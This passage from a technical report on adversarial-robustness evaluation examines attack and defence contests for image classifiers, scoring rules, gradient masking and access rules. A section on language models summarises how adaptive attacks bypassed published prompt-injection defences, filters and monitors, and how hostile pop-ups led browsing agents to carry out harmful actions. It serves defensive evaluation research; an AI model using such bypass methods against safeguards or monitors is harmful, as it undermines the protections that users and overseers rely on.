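| Attack A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Reference | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

A gets a perfect score despite failing on the fourth image. That image is the hardest, so it sets ε₀, and the formula stops measuring at the distortion where B breaks it. B therefore gets no credit for succeeding where A fails. According to the conference version, an attack scores 1 only if it finds the smallest perturbation for every image, but A scores 1 here without doing so.

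In a test with thousands of images, the single hardest image has little effect on the score. The penalty for failing is also smaller on a hard image than on an easy one. If ε₀ is 0.6, the penalty is 0.4 on an image that needs a distortion of 0.2, but only 0.1 on one that needs 0.5. An attack that gives up on hard images therefore loses relatively little.

Because ε₀ depends on the hardest image, adding one image can also reverse the ranking. Suppose both attacks need a distortion of 1.0 on a fifth image. This raises ε₀ to 1.0, so A now loses 0.4 for failing on the fourth image, and B moves ahead by 0.89 to 0.86.

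A third attack can reverse the order again, even though A's and B's results stay the same. If it breaks the fifth image at 0.65 and fails on the others, ε₀ falls to 0.65 and A leads B by 0.96 to 0.79. On a real leaderboard, a new entry is most likely to reverse the order of two existing ones if their scores are close and at least one of them often fails.

Organisers could prevent these reversals by choosing the upper limit in advance, but they would then be deciding how heavily to penalise a failure. On the original four images, A leads if the limit is between 0.2 and 0.9, and B leads if it is above 0.9.

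The area also gives equal weight to every distortion up to ε₀. The published L∞ curves for one defended CIFAR-10 model extend to about 0.25, roughly eight times the usual budget of 8/255. If ε₀ is near the end of that range, most of the score comes from distortions too large for a contest with the usual budget.

### Results for 102 programs

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 programs that implement 20 attacks, taken from the original researchers' code and six software libraries. They ran the programs against five models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, then dropped some that did poorly and ran the rest against four models on 5,000 ImageNet images. They report 815 experiments, but the 510 they list for CIFAR-10 and the 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

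The highest average optimality scores, as percentages, were:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| L∞ | APGDt, 97.6 | APGDt, 99.2 |

APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and APGDt runs it towards several wrong labels and keeps the best result. Both are fixed-budget attacks, so their allowance was split into ten runs, but they still competed with minimum-distortion attacks such as σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues take this as evidence that shrinking the steps helps, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

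The scores differ most from plain success rates on a CIFAR-10 model with masked gradients, which the researchers included deliberately. In the L2 tests, one version of the DeepFool attack eventually fooled this model on every image but scored 0.9 per cent because its changes to the images were so large. One version of APGD also succeeded on every image and scored 95.8 per cent.

Two other attacks on the same model resemble A and B. ALMA, a minimum-distortion attack, broke every image but scored 37.6 per cent. One version of APGDt broke 99.3 per cent of the images and scored 90.5 per cent. Their curves must cross, because APGDt does better over part of the measured range but ALMA has the higher final success rate.

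Some published scores for attacks that often fail do not fit the formula. The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD made one forward call to a defended CIFAR-10 model and computed no gradients. Its success rate of 7.6 per cent equals the share of images that the model mislabels without any attack, so its optimality should be zero. The appendix lists its L2 optimality as 70.9 per cent, higher than the 68.5 per cent for a version of PDPGD that succeeded on every image. Another attack, which succeeded on 8.6 per cent of images, scored only 4.3 per cent.

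At least one such score affects the main results. VFGA, an L0 attack, ranks third on ImageNet with 71.2 per cent, although it failed on more than a third of the images. The scores printed beside its curves for the four models average 46.9, which would put it fourth, behind PDPGD. For the other four attacks in that ranking, the scores beside the curves match the table. Most of the other leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so this problem probably has little effect on their ranks.

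### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD program scored 90.9 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the version in ART, another library. ART's version starts each run from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up calls, so the attack reaches the call limit before it can try smaller values of ε.

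On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent for L2 and 97.0 for L∞, while the original scored 36.2 and 39.1. The researchers attribute the difference to the loss function. The original uses the standard cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version uses one based on the gaps between the model's raw class scores.

These results compare programs with their default settings, under a particular limit. ART's version of APGD might do far better with one starting point or a higher limit, so its low score is weak evidence against the algorithm. But the score is a good reason not to trust a defence tested only with that program.

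Cinà and colleagues also list five programming errors in the attack software:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes unless every starting image fools the model.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB attack crashes under L1, because the code has no case for that distance.
- ART's JSMA attack has no untargeted version.
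- The Foolbox library's FMN attack crashes under L0 when it tries to bring the image back within the allowed range.

The missing version of JSMA is arguably a missing feature rather than an error. A crash is at least easy to notice, but a program that runs normally and finds poor adversarial examples can make a weak defence look strong.

### One score or several attacks

Computation affects AttackBench's score only through the 2,000-call limit, so an attack does not score higher for using fewer calls. On CIFAR-10 under L0, VFGA averaged 406 calls per image and scored 80.2 per cent, while σ-zero averaged 1,998 and scored 98.4. The conference version nevertheless describes optimality as accounting for both effectiveness and efficiency.

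The alternative is to publish every undominated attack, meaning every attack that no other attack dominates. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on success rate, distortion and computation, and better on at least one of them.

The leading L1 attacks on ImageNet show how such a list would work. All five succeeded on every image, so only distortion and computation separate them. Optimality stands in for distortion here:

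| Attack | Optimality | Calls per image | Running time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 98.0% | 1,366 | 1,086 |
| PDPGD | 97.3% | 1,998 | 339 |
| APGDt | 94.8% | 1,117 | 990 |
| ALMA | 92.5% | 1,946 | 359 |
| EAD | 90.7% | 609 | 78 |

If computation means calls, the undominated attacks are APGD, APGDt and EAD. PDPGD is dominated because APGD has a higher score and makes fewer calls. If it means running time, PDPGD replaces APGDt on the list. Much of APGD's extra running time probably comes from the software. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, AdvLib's L1 version of APGD took 284 seconds, compared with 892 for the original. AdvLib is the only library tested that can try a different ε for each image in a batch.

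A single ranking does not show that EAD, the elastic-net attack, and APGD suit different uses. EAD is last on optimality but appears on both lists. It reaches 93 per cent of APGD's score with less than half the calls, which makes it a candidate for adversarial training. APGD is the better choice for testing a finished defence.

Using optimality in place of distortion also hides some of the disagreement between measures. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A needs less distortion and B succeeds more often, yet their scores of 1.00 and 0.75 make A look clearly better. A stricter test for removal would compare the full curves and would remove fewer attacks, since an attack would drop out only if another had a curve at least as high everywhere and used no more computation.

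An organiser cannot pick a winner from a list of 30 undominated attacks, which is the main practical argument for a single score. The list also treats tiny advantages like large ones, so an attack can stay on it by using one call fewer than its closest rival. Even a useless attack can qualify. TorchAttacks' version of APGD would be undominated on the defended CIFAR-10 model because it made only one call and every other attack made more. To exclude such attacks, organisers would have to set a minimum success rate, which is another choice that affects the result.

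With a single score, teams also know in advance which trade-offs the organisers will reward, so they can decide how to spend their time. The weights are still arbitrary, but they are the same for everyone, and nobody can adjust them to favour a particular entry.

I would award a competition's prizes by a single score announced in advance, and publish the distortion and number of calls for every image so that others can apply different rules. AttackBench already records both, and researchers can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. But its stored results do not show what an attack had found at earlier points in its run, such as whether σ-zero would still beat VFGA if σ-zero had to stop after 406 calls.

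## What the attacker may see and query

AttackBench lets every attack compute the model's gradients. Competition rules range from allowing no queries, as at NIPS 2017, to letting people read the agent's replies and try again, as in Gray Swan's contests.

Extra access cannot hurt an ideal attacker, who can always ignore it. If r is the smallest distortion at which the best possible attack fools a model on a given image, then

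r(gradients) ≤ r(labels) ≤ r(no queries).

A defence can therefore do well under one access rule and fail completely under one that gives the attacker more access. This happened to the methods behind the two highest-ranked defences of 2017.

### No queries

Without queries, an attacker has to rely on transfer from surrogate models. An iterative attack tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share, while a one-step attack transfers better but is weaker to begin with. TSAIL, the team that won both attack tracks at NIPS 2017, eased this trade-off by adding momentum. At each step its program computed

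g ← μ · g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g),

where ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values and α is the step size. The team set μ to 1 for untargeted attacks, so all the gradients so far counted equally and a quirk in any one of them had less influence.

The rule favours teams with many different surrogates. Kurakin and colleagues include results from the runner-up, Sangxia Huang, who tested his untargeted attack on models he had left out of his surrogate set. With distortion limited to 16/255, the attack fooled an ordinary network on 92 per cent of images, but two adversarially trained networks on only 63 and 58 per cent.

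Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. TSAIL found that its targeted attacks did not transfer, so it aimed them at several commonly used networks. The best targeted score of 0.402 therefore probably depended heavily on defenders having built their entries on the same public networks.

A high defence score under this rule means that adversarial examples built on other models seldom work on this one. A defender can achieve that by making the model differ from the likely surrogates, even if many other adversarial examples would still fool it.

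TSAIL also won the defence track, using a denoiser, a network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a first version trained to restore the original pixels. This version raised accuracy only from 14.5 to 20.0 per cent on images attacked with a budget of 4/255 by someone with access to the classifier but not the denoiser. It removed some of the noise, but the remainder grew as it passed through the classifier's layers.

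They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where x̂ is the cleaned image and f_l is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The denoiser no longer has to restore every pixel, as long as the classifier reacts to the cleaned image as it would to the original.

The second-placed team's defence, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), enlarges each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. There are 12,528 possible patterns. Noise tuned to exact pixel positions tends to stop working after the image has moved. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced an undefended Inception-v3 to 0 per cent accuracy, but with the random layers in front, the same network labelled 96.9 per cent of the attacked images correctly. Against the one-step attack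 with a budget of 10/255, the layers raised accuracy only from 33.0 to 52.4 per cent.

The competition entry combined these layers with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image. Sizes ranged from 310 to 330, which gives 3,794 patterns, or twice that with the random mirroring the team added. The network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th, and the combination scored 0.924.

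### A thousand labels

With decision-only access, an attacker can start from an image that the model already mislabels and move it towards the original, checking after each step that the label is still wrong. A binary search can locate the boundary along a line to within about a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries. Choosing the line is difficult because an image in the Adversarial Vision Challenge has 12,288 values, and a single label doesn't show which of them to change.

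The rule therefore favours attackers who can narrow the search. The team that came second in the untargeted track drew its random changes on a 10 by 10 colour grid, which has only 300 values, and stretched the result over the centre of the picture. The team ttbrunner used smooth noise because it reasoned that denoisers and random resizing, two defences that had done well in 2017, mostly remove fine detail. The team was relying on knowledge of what defenders usually do, since it could not see inside any particular defence.

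Transfer attacks remain useful even when the attacker can query the target. In Brendel and colleagues' outline, the winning targeted attack builds three candidate images on surrogate models and keeps the one closest to the original image that fools the target. Checking the candidates uses three of the 1,000 allowed queries.

A high defence score in this contest means attackers who could test their images on the model still needed large changes to fool it within 1,000 queries. This is a stronger result than withstanding transfer attacks alone. The score also depends on the query limit, because an attacker with more queries could keep moving the image closer to the original.

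### Gradients and gradient masking

Giving the attacker access to gradients favours iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent, because the attacker does not have to guess in which direction to change the input. Under this rule, a high defence score is good evidence of robustness only if the gradients are informative.

The two-pixel classifier from the start of this report outputs "dog" when 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero. Suppose its designer makes it report a probability of exactly 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. The probability no longer changes when a pixel changes slightly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the original image. The classifier appears to withstand the attack at every budget, but lowering both pixels by 16/255 still turns "dog" into "banana" because the boundary has not moved.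 An attacker could find this change by using the score before rounding or by querying the model for labels.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and a way round each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can be to leave the image alone.
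- Randomised defences give a different gradient on every run. The attacker averages the gradient over several runs.
- Defences that process an image through a long loop can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, or again substitutes an approximation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examines nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers had claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

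One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Despite the higher reported accuracy, the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the designers trained it against an attack that the encoding itself had weakened.

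The 67 per cent result suggested that something was wrong, because an attack without access to the model should not beat a good attack with access. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of masking. The other four are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not, that a larger budget does not bring more success, and that an attack with unlimited distortion still fails on some images.

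A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and they warn against relying on the list alone.

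### The 2017 defences with gradients

Two groups tested the winning denoiser with full access. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the code and trained model that its designers had released. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, built their own versions of both the denoiser and the randomisation defence, which Athalye and colleagues also tested. The accuracies on ImageNet were:

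| Defence | Tested by | L∞ budget | Under the designers' type of attack | With full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Athalye and Carlini | 4/255 | – | 0% |
| Randomisation | Uesato and colleagues | 2/255 | 36% | About 1% |
| Randomisation | Athalye and colleagues | About 8/255 | 32.8% | 0.0% |

The smallest budget in the 2017 contest was 4/255, so Uesato and colleagues needed only half of it.

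The denoiser is an ordinary network with no random steps, and it did not mask its gradients. Athalye and Carlini ran standard projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together. They could also make the classifier assign any label they chose to every image. The designers' "white-box" attacks gained little from that access because they used the classifier's gradients but ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker does not know about the defence.

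The randomisation defence did make gradients unreliable. Its designers had tried attacks on fixed sets of resizing patterns, and Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all 12,528 as computationally impossible. But an attacker does not have to try them all. If t is a random pattern, then

∇E[J(t(x), y)] = E[∇J(t(x), y)],

so the average gradient over a few random patterns estimates the gradient over all of them, much as a poll estimates an election result. The attacker draws new patterns at every step, which stops the noise from fitting one particular set.

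Athalye and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful only if the defence gave the wrong label in all ten trials, and still succeeded on every image. An example that fooled 90 per cent of patterns would pass that test only 35 per cent of the time, so their examples must have worked on nearly every pattern.

These tests are stronger evidence against the methods than against the competition entries. Both groups put the random layers in front of a network without adversarial training, while the entry used an adversarially trained one. Uesato and colleagues tested the parts separately to see what each contributed. The full entry might have kept some accuracy in a white-box test, but probably because of the adversarial training. Averaging over 30 patterns would not have helped much, since an average varies less from run to run and is easier to attack.

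Adversarial training held up better. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 47 per cent accuracy under projected gradient descent. To check whether training had merely hidden the gradients, Uesato and colleagues attacked the network again without them, estimating the slope from the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points. Accuracy under this second attack was 51 per cent, and the attack succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. It should have succeeded on many more if the gradients had been hidden. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but the same kind of attack had reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-based defence from 15 per cent to zero.

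The winning defences of the Adversarial Vision Challenge all used adversarial training. After the contest, Brendel and colleagues tested the three winners and two baseline models against four gradient-based attacks with full access to the models. The winners had been substantially more robust than the baselines in the contest, but this advantage carried over only "to a small extent", so the contest results had exaggerated the improvement.

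In the same comparison, the five winning attacks saw only labels and had 1,000 queries per image, but they came much closer to the results of the gradient-based attacks than the baseline attacks had. Brendel and colleagues conclude that hiding the gradients or limiting the number of queries is not enough to make a deployed model safe.

### Attacks on language-model defences

For images, a short program that follows gradients breaks most defences far better than any person could. For language models, people often do better than such programs. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word outright, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Gradients are therefore a poor guide for attacking language models, and withholding them hinders the attacker much less than it does with images.

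Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in 2025 with four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to propose better attacks, using the results of earlier ones as a reward.
- Search keeps the more successful attacks and has a language model vary them.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence themselves.

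The researchers defined three levels of access: full knowledge of the model, its outputs with their scores, and its outputs alone. For each defence they chose the attack that they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but these attacks did much better:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
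| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they mostly kept the tests from each original paper. Some of those tests check whether a model gives harmful information, others check whether an agent misuses its tools, and StruQ's checks only whether the model prints a set phrase. A gap between 71 and 90 per cent therefore does not establish that PIGuard is a better filter than the other three, though it may well be.

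Comparing results within one defence is safer. MetaSecAlign had let through only 2 per cent of fixed attacks prepared in advance. Relying on that figure would repeat the mistake of testing the denoiser with attacks designed without taking it into account.

Tests of the MELON defence show roughly how much it helps to keep a design secret. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request, hidden from the attacker, and raises an alarm if the model tries to use the same tools in both runs. A search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know this design and 95 per cent when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

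After each attempt, the search used to attack the filters received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A real attacker might see only the verdict, and without the score could not tell which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. A company could withhold the score, although the human participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

When people attack a system live by trial and error, those who can work out from a reply why an attempt failed have an advantage. If an agent does well in such a contest, the entrants found few successful attacks with the skill, time and information they had. Of these three, information is the easiest for organisers to change. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge hid the names of the models, whereas Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system.

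*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses hostile pop-ups to test agents that browse websites for a user. The automated attacker knows how an agent's defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its weights or gradients. It can revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback.

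An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as downloading a file, before the defence raises an alarm. On average, attacks succeeded 91.87 per cent of the time against agents that see only screenshots (across 10 defence configurations) and 91.99 per cent of the time against agents that can also read the page's structure (across 11 configurations).

A written explanation of why a defence flagged an attack can reveal far more than a label, so ten rounds with such explanations may not restrict an attacker more than the 1,000 queries of the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Query limits are therefore hard to compare unless the rules also specify what the attacker receives in response. Some of the attacks also worked on other agents without further changes, so an attacker may need fewer than ten rounds with the final target.

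### Rules that bind the defender

Access also depends on what the defence may do between queries. AIcrowd's rules for the Adversarial Vision Challenge required every classifier to be stateless, deterministic and able to handle one image at a time. This excluded defences that remember earlier images, give random outputs or need a batch of images.

Defences had to give deterministic answers, which ruled out random resizing as the 2017 runner-up had used it. Determinism helps attackers who use labels to search for the decision boundary. If such a search takes ten queries and a random defence gives a misleading answer to one query in five, all ten answers are right only 11 per cent of the time. The attacker can raise this to 55 per cent by repeating each query five times and taking the majority answer, but that uses 50 queries. Without the rule, randomness could therefore improve a defence's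 score in a contest limited to 1,000 queries, even if it removed no adversarial examples.

The rule does not prevent every version of the trick. A model could calculate its resizing pattern from the pixel values, so that the same image always gets the same pattern but a slightly altered one gets another. That would satisfy the rule as written and still make the boundary look irregular to an attacker. The organisers supplied a baseline model with "frozen" noise, meaning noise fixed in advance.

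The ban on memory excludes a defence that could work in practice. An attack that relies on labels may send hundreds of nearly identical pictures in a row, and a real service could notice this and block the account. The attacker might then spread the queries over many accounts, and the contest could not test whether the defence would still work. The contest's results apply to a classifier on its own, and may exaggerate the danger to a service that monitors its users' queries.

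Handling one image at a time also stopped defences from comparing images altered by the same attack. At NIPS 2017, defences received images in batches of 100, and one attack had altered every image in a batch with the same budget. A defence could in principle have looked for a pattern that the images shared. Such a defence would have been of little use outside the contest, where an ordinary user's photograph does not arrive with 99 others that the same attacker has altered.

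### Which access is realistic

Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely on practical systems, so it is more desirable to defend against attackers without access to the model. Brendel and colleagues consider access to gradients useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario, since an attacker would not have the gradients of a self-driving car. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Liao's denoiser to zero, but still credit it with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model.

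One of the ICLR defences rebuilds an image out of small patches from clean pictures. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how the rebuilding works.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, including the model's weights. But they say a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and query the model. Athalye and Carlini add that any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be present. In their experience, defences that fail with white-box access also tend to fail without it.

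The denoiser's accuracy was 95 per cent in the contest and zero under white-box attack. This looks like an exception, but the contest withheld queries as well as weights, and attackers did not know which defences they would face. The contest therefore does not show how the denoiser would have done against an attacker who could send it 1,000 images. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can use queries to train a copy of the target and then compute gradients on the copy.

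A defence's design is also hard to keep secret. Both leading 2017 teams published their code, and the Adversarial Vision Challenge required entrants to open-source theirs to be included in the final scoring. Anyone who deploys a published defence should assume that attackers have read it.

The right rule depends on who will use the result. A company that runs a private classifier and never shows its output to outsiders can learn something from a contest without queries. If customers can see the label, the company needs a test that allows attackers about as many queries as its service would allow. Someone who plans to publish the model's weights needs a white-box test by people who know the defence. So does a researcher who wants to know whether the defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. An agent that reads strangers' emails needs to be tested by attackers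 who can rewrite a message after seeing what the agent did with the last one.

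## Which opponents count and how scores are averaged

An entry's score depends on which attacks or defences it is tested against, so organisers have to decide which opponents count and how to combine the results. At NIPS 2017, ranking entries by their worst result instead of their average would have changed the winners of the defence and untargeted attack tracks.

### The 2017 tables

Kurakin and colleagues ranked defences by average accuracy over all the attacks that counted. After the contest they also calculated a worst-case score, a defence's accuracy against the single attack that did it most damage:

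worst(d) = min_a (1/N) · Σ_k [d(a(x_k)) = y_k].

The sum counts the images that defence d still labels correctly after attack a has altered them, and the minimum picks out the most damaging attack. These were the top five defences, the entry with the best worst case, and the organisers' best baseline:

| Place | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
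| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL's denoiser mislabelled 88 per cent of the images from one attack. Its points and score imply that 145 attacks counted, or 725,000 altered images. The denoiser mislabelled 33,956 of them, and about 4,400 of those errors, or 13 per cent, came from that one attack. Its accuracy against the other 144 attacks averaged 95.9 per cent. Moraes's defence had an average accuracy eight points lower than the denoiser's, but its accuracy did not fall below 53.6 per cent against any attack that counted.

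The averages also include many weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker than the untargeted ones. A defence gets as much credit for resisting a targeted attack as for resisting the best attack.

For an untargeted attack, the worst case is its lowest success rate against any one defence:

| Place | Untargeted attack | Average success | Worst case |
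|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |

TSAIL won by half a percentage point, but Sangxia had the highest worst-case score of any attack. An analysis posted on Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, ranked iwiwi first. It used an idea similar to PageRank, a web search method that ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. The iwiwi team takes this result as evidence that its attack works especially well against strong defences. However, the attack had the lowest worst-case score of the top five, so at least one defence largely withstood it.

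### Copies and crashes

An average also changes when someone enters a near-copy of an existing opponent. Suppose attacks X and Y face two defences, and a third team then submits a copy of the second one:

| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Average | Average with the copy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 50% | 36.7% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 30% | 45% | 40% | 30% |

X leads before the copy arrives and Y leads afterwards, although neither attack has changed. The worst case stays the same.

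The 2017 result was nearly as fragile. Sangxia's attack had a success rate of at least 34.1 per cent against every defence, but one defence held TSAIL's attack to 13.6 per cent. Each extra copy of that defence would therefore have given Sangxia at least 1,024 more points than TSAIL. TSAIL won by 2,514 points, so three extra copies would have put Sangxia first. The defence track was more stable. By the same reasoning, Moraes would have needed up to 29 extra copies of the attack that hurt TSAIL's denoiser most to move ahead of it.

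Exact copies are unlikely, but many entries share parts. The second- and fourth-placed defences of 2017 and the organisers' baseline all used published adversarially trained networks from the same family. Organisers who pick the opponents can create the same imbalance. At CVPR 2021, five of the 15 secret models in the tables of Dong and colleagues came from a single paper on adversarial training, so that paper's models made up a third of the final score's weight. Only two of the 15 were ImageNet models, so an attack that gained one point on every CIFAR-10 model and lost six on each ImageNet model would have scored higher overall.

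Removing an opponent can change the ranking too. If defence 2 crashes on one image and the organisers drop it, X leads Y by 90 to 60. The 2017 rule against crashes and time-outs removed 2 of 107 defences and 11 of 156 attacks as opponents.

The rule is reasonable but has side effects. If one team's images crash a defence, that defence is excluded from every attack's score, including those of attacks it handled. A strong attack that misses the time limit on one batch out of 50 still earns points on the other 49, but no longer counts against any defence. Leaving out one attack can change a defence's average by less than a point, but if that attack was the most damaging, the defence's worst-case score may rise a great deal.

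### Weights that ignore copies

A scoring rule can correct for copies automatically. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which treats scoring as a game between two players. One picks an attack to maximise the success rate, and the other picks a defence to minimise it. Both may choose at random among several options. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy, and each defence's weight is the probability that the second player picks it.

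In the example, the second player always picks defence 2, because it is harder for both attacks. X therefore scores 10 per cent and Y scores 30 per cent. If there are two copies of defence 2, the player divides the weight between them and the scores stay the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance, and points out that it lets organisers accept every entry without screening for duplicates.

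The drawback is that the results against defence 1 no longer matter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge competitors on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that a method which ignores copied tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The number of copies can be useful information. For example, if most companies run the same public network, an attack that beats it matters more than one that beats a network nobody uses.

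Nash averaging can also fail to produce a winner. If Y had succeeded 20 per cent of the time against defence 1 and 60 per cent against defence 2, the weights would be 5/12 and 7/12, and both attacks would score 43.3 per cent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges that the weights depend on the entrants and that the method takes control away from the user.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that copies of the competitors being ranked can distort Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but cannot change the winner under a voting method called Ranked Pairs. If attacks were ranked by this method, the defences would be the voters, so a copied defence would still get an extra vote.

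### Scoring against the current top five

The Adversarial Vision Challenge counted only the five strongest opponents, so weak entries could not inflate anyone's score. Between evaluation rounds, Brendel and colleagues scored each new submission against the leaders from the latest round. Twice during the contest, they froze submissions for 72 hours, drew up new lists of leaders, and rescored every entry against them, so a team's score could change even if its program had not.

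Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores circular, since the top models depend on which attacks are strongest and the top attacks depend on which models are. The loop may have no stable answer. Suppose only one leader counts on each side, and two attacks need these distortions to fool two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack V | 1 | 4 |
| Attack W | 4 | 1 |

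If V is the leading attack, model 2 does better than model 1 and becomes the leading model. W needs less distortion than V against model 2, so W becomes the leading attack. Model 1 does better than model 2 against W, so model 1 becomes the leading model and V leads the attacks again.

The organisers avoided this circularity by using knockout rounds. They started by running every attack against every model, which required no list of leaders. Once ten of each were left, they ran each remaining attack against each remaining model on the full set of 200 images and used the results to determine the top five.

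The final used the same knockout procedure, so only the first ten images compared every model with every attack. Brendel and colleagues say that the circularity did not affect the final evaluation because every model faced every attack. But an attack that did badly in general and broke the eventual winning model would probably have been eliminated early, and so would not have affected that model's score. Taking the worst case over the five best all-round attacks, rather than over all attacks, can therefore miss an attack that is strong against only a particular model.

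In another respect the contest was stricter than the 2017 worst-case score, because it scored each image by the most damaging of the five attacks. Suppose one attack fools a defence on the first half of the images and another fools it on the second half. The 2017 formula gives a worst case of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image. Moraes's 53.6 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that survived all 145 attacks.

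The rule for attacks was much more lenient. The organisers pooled the distortions from all five models and took the median, so even if an attack failed completely against two models, its median could still be the distortion of a successful attempt.

### Known and secret opponents

Teams that know their opponents can tune their entries against them. The 2017 contest had three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, before the final deadline of 1 October. The best entries beat the baselines by wider margins as the rounds went on. Some of this was general progress, but teams also learned from one another. The fourth-placed defence, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, blurred fine detail with a filter before classifying the image. He reports that during the contest attackers developed smoother perturbations, which fooled such defences 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

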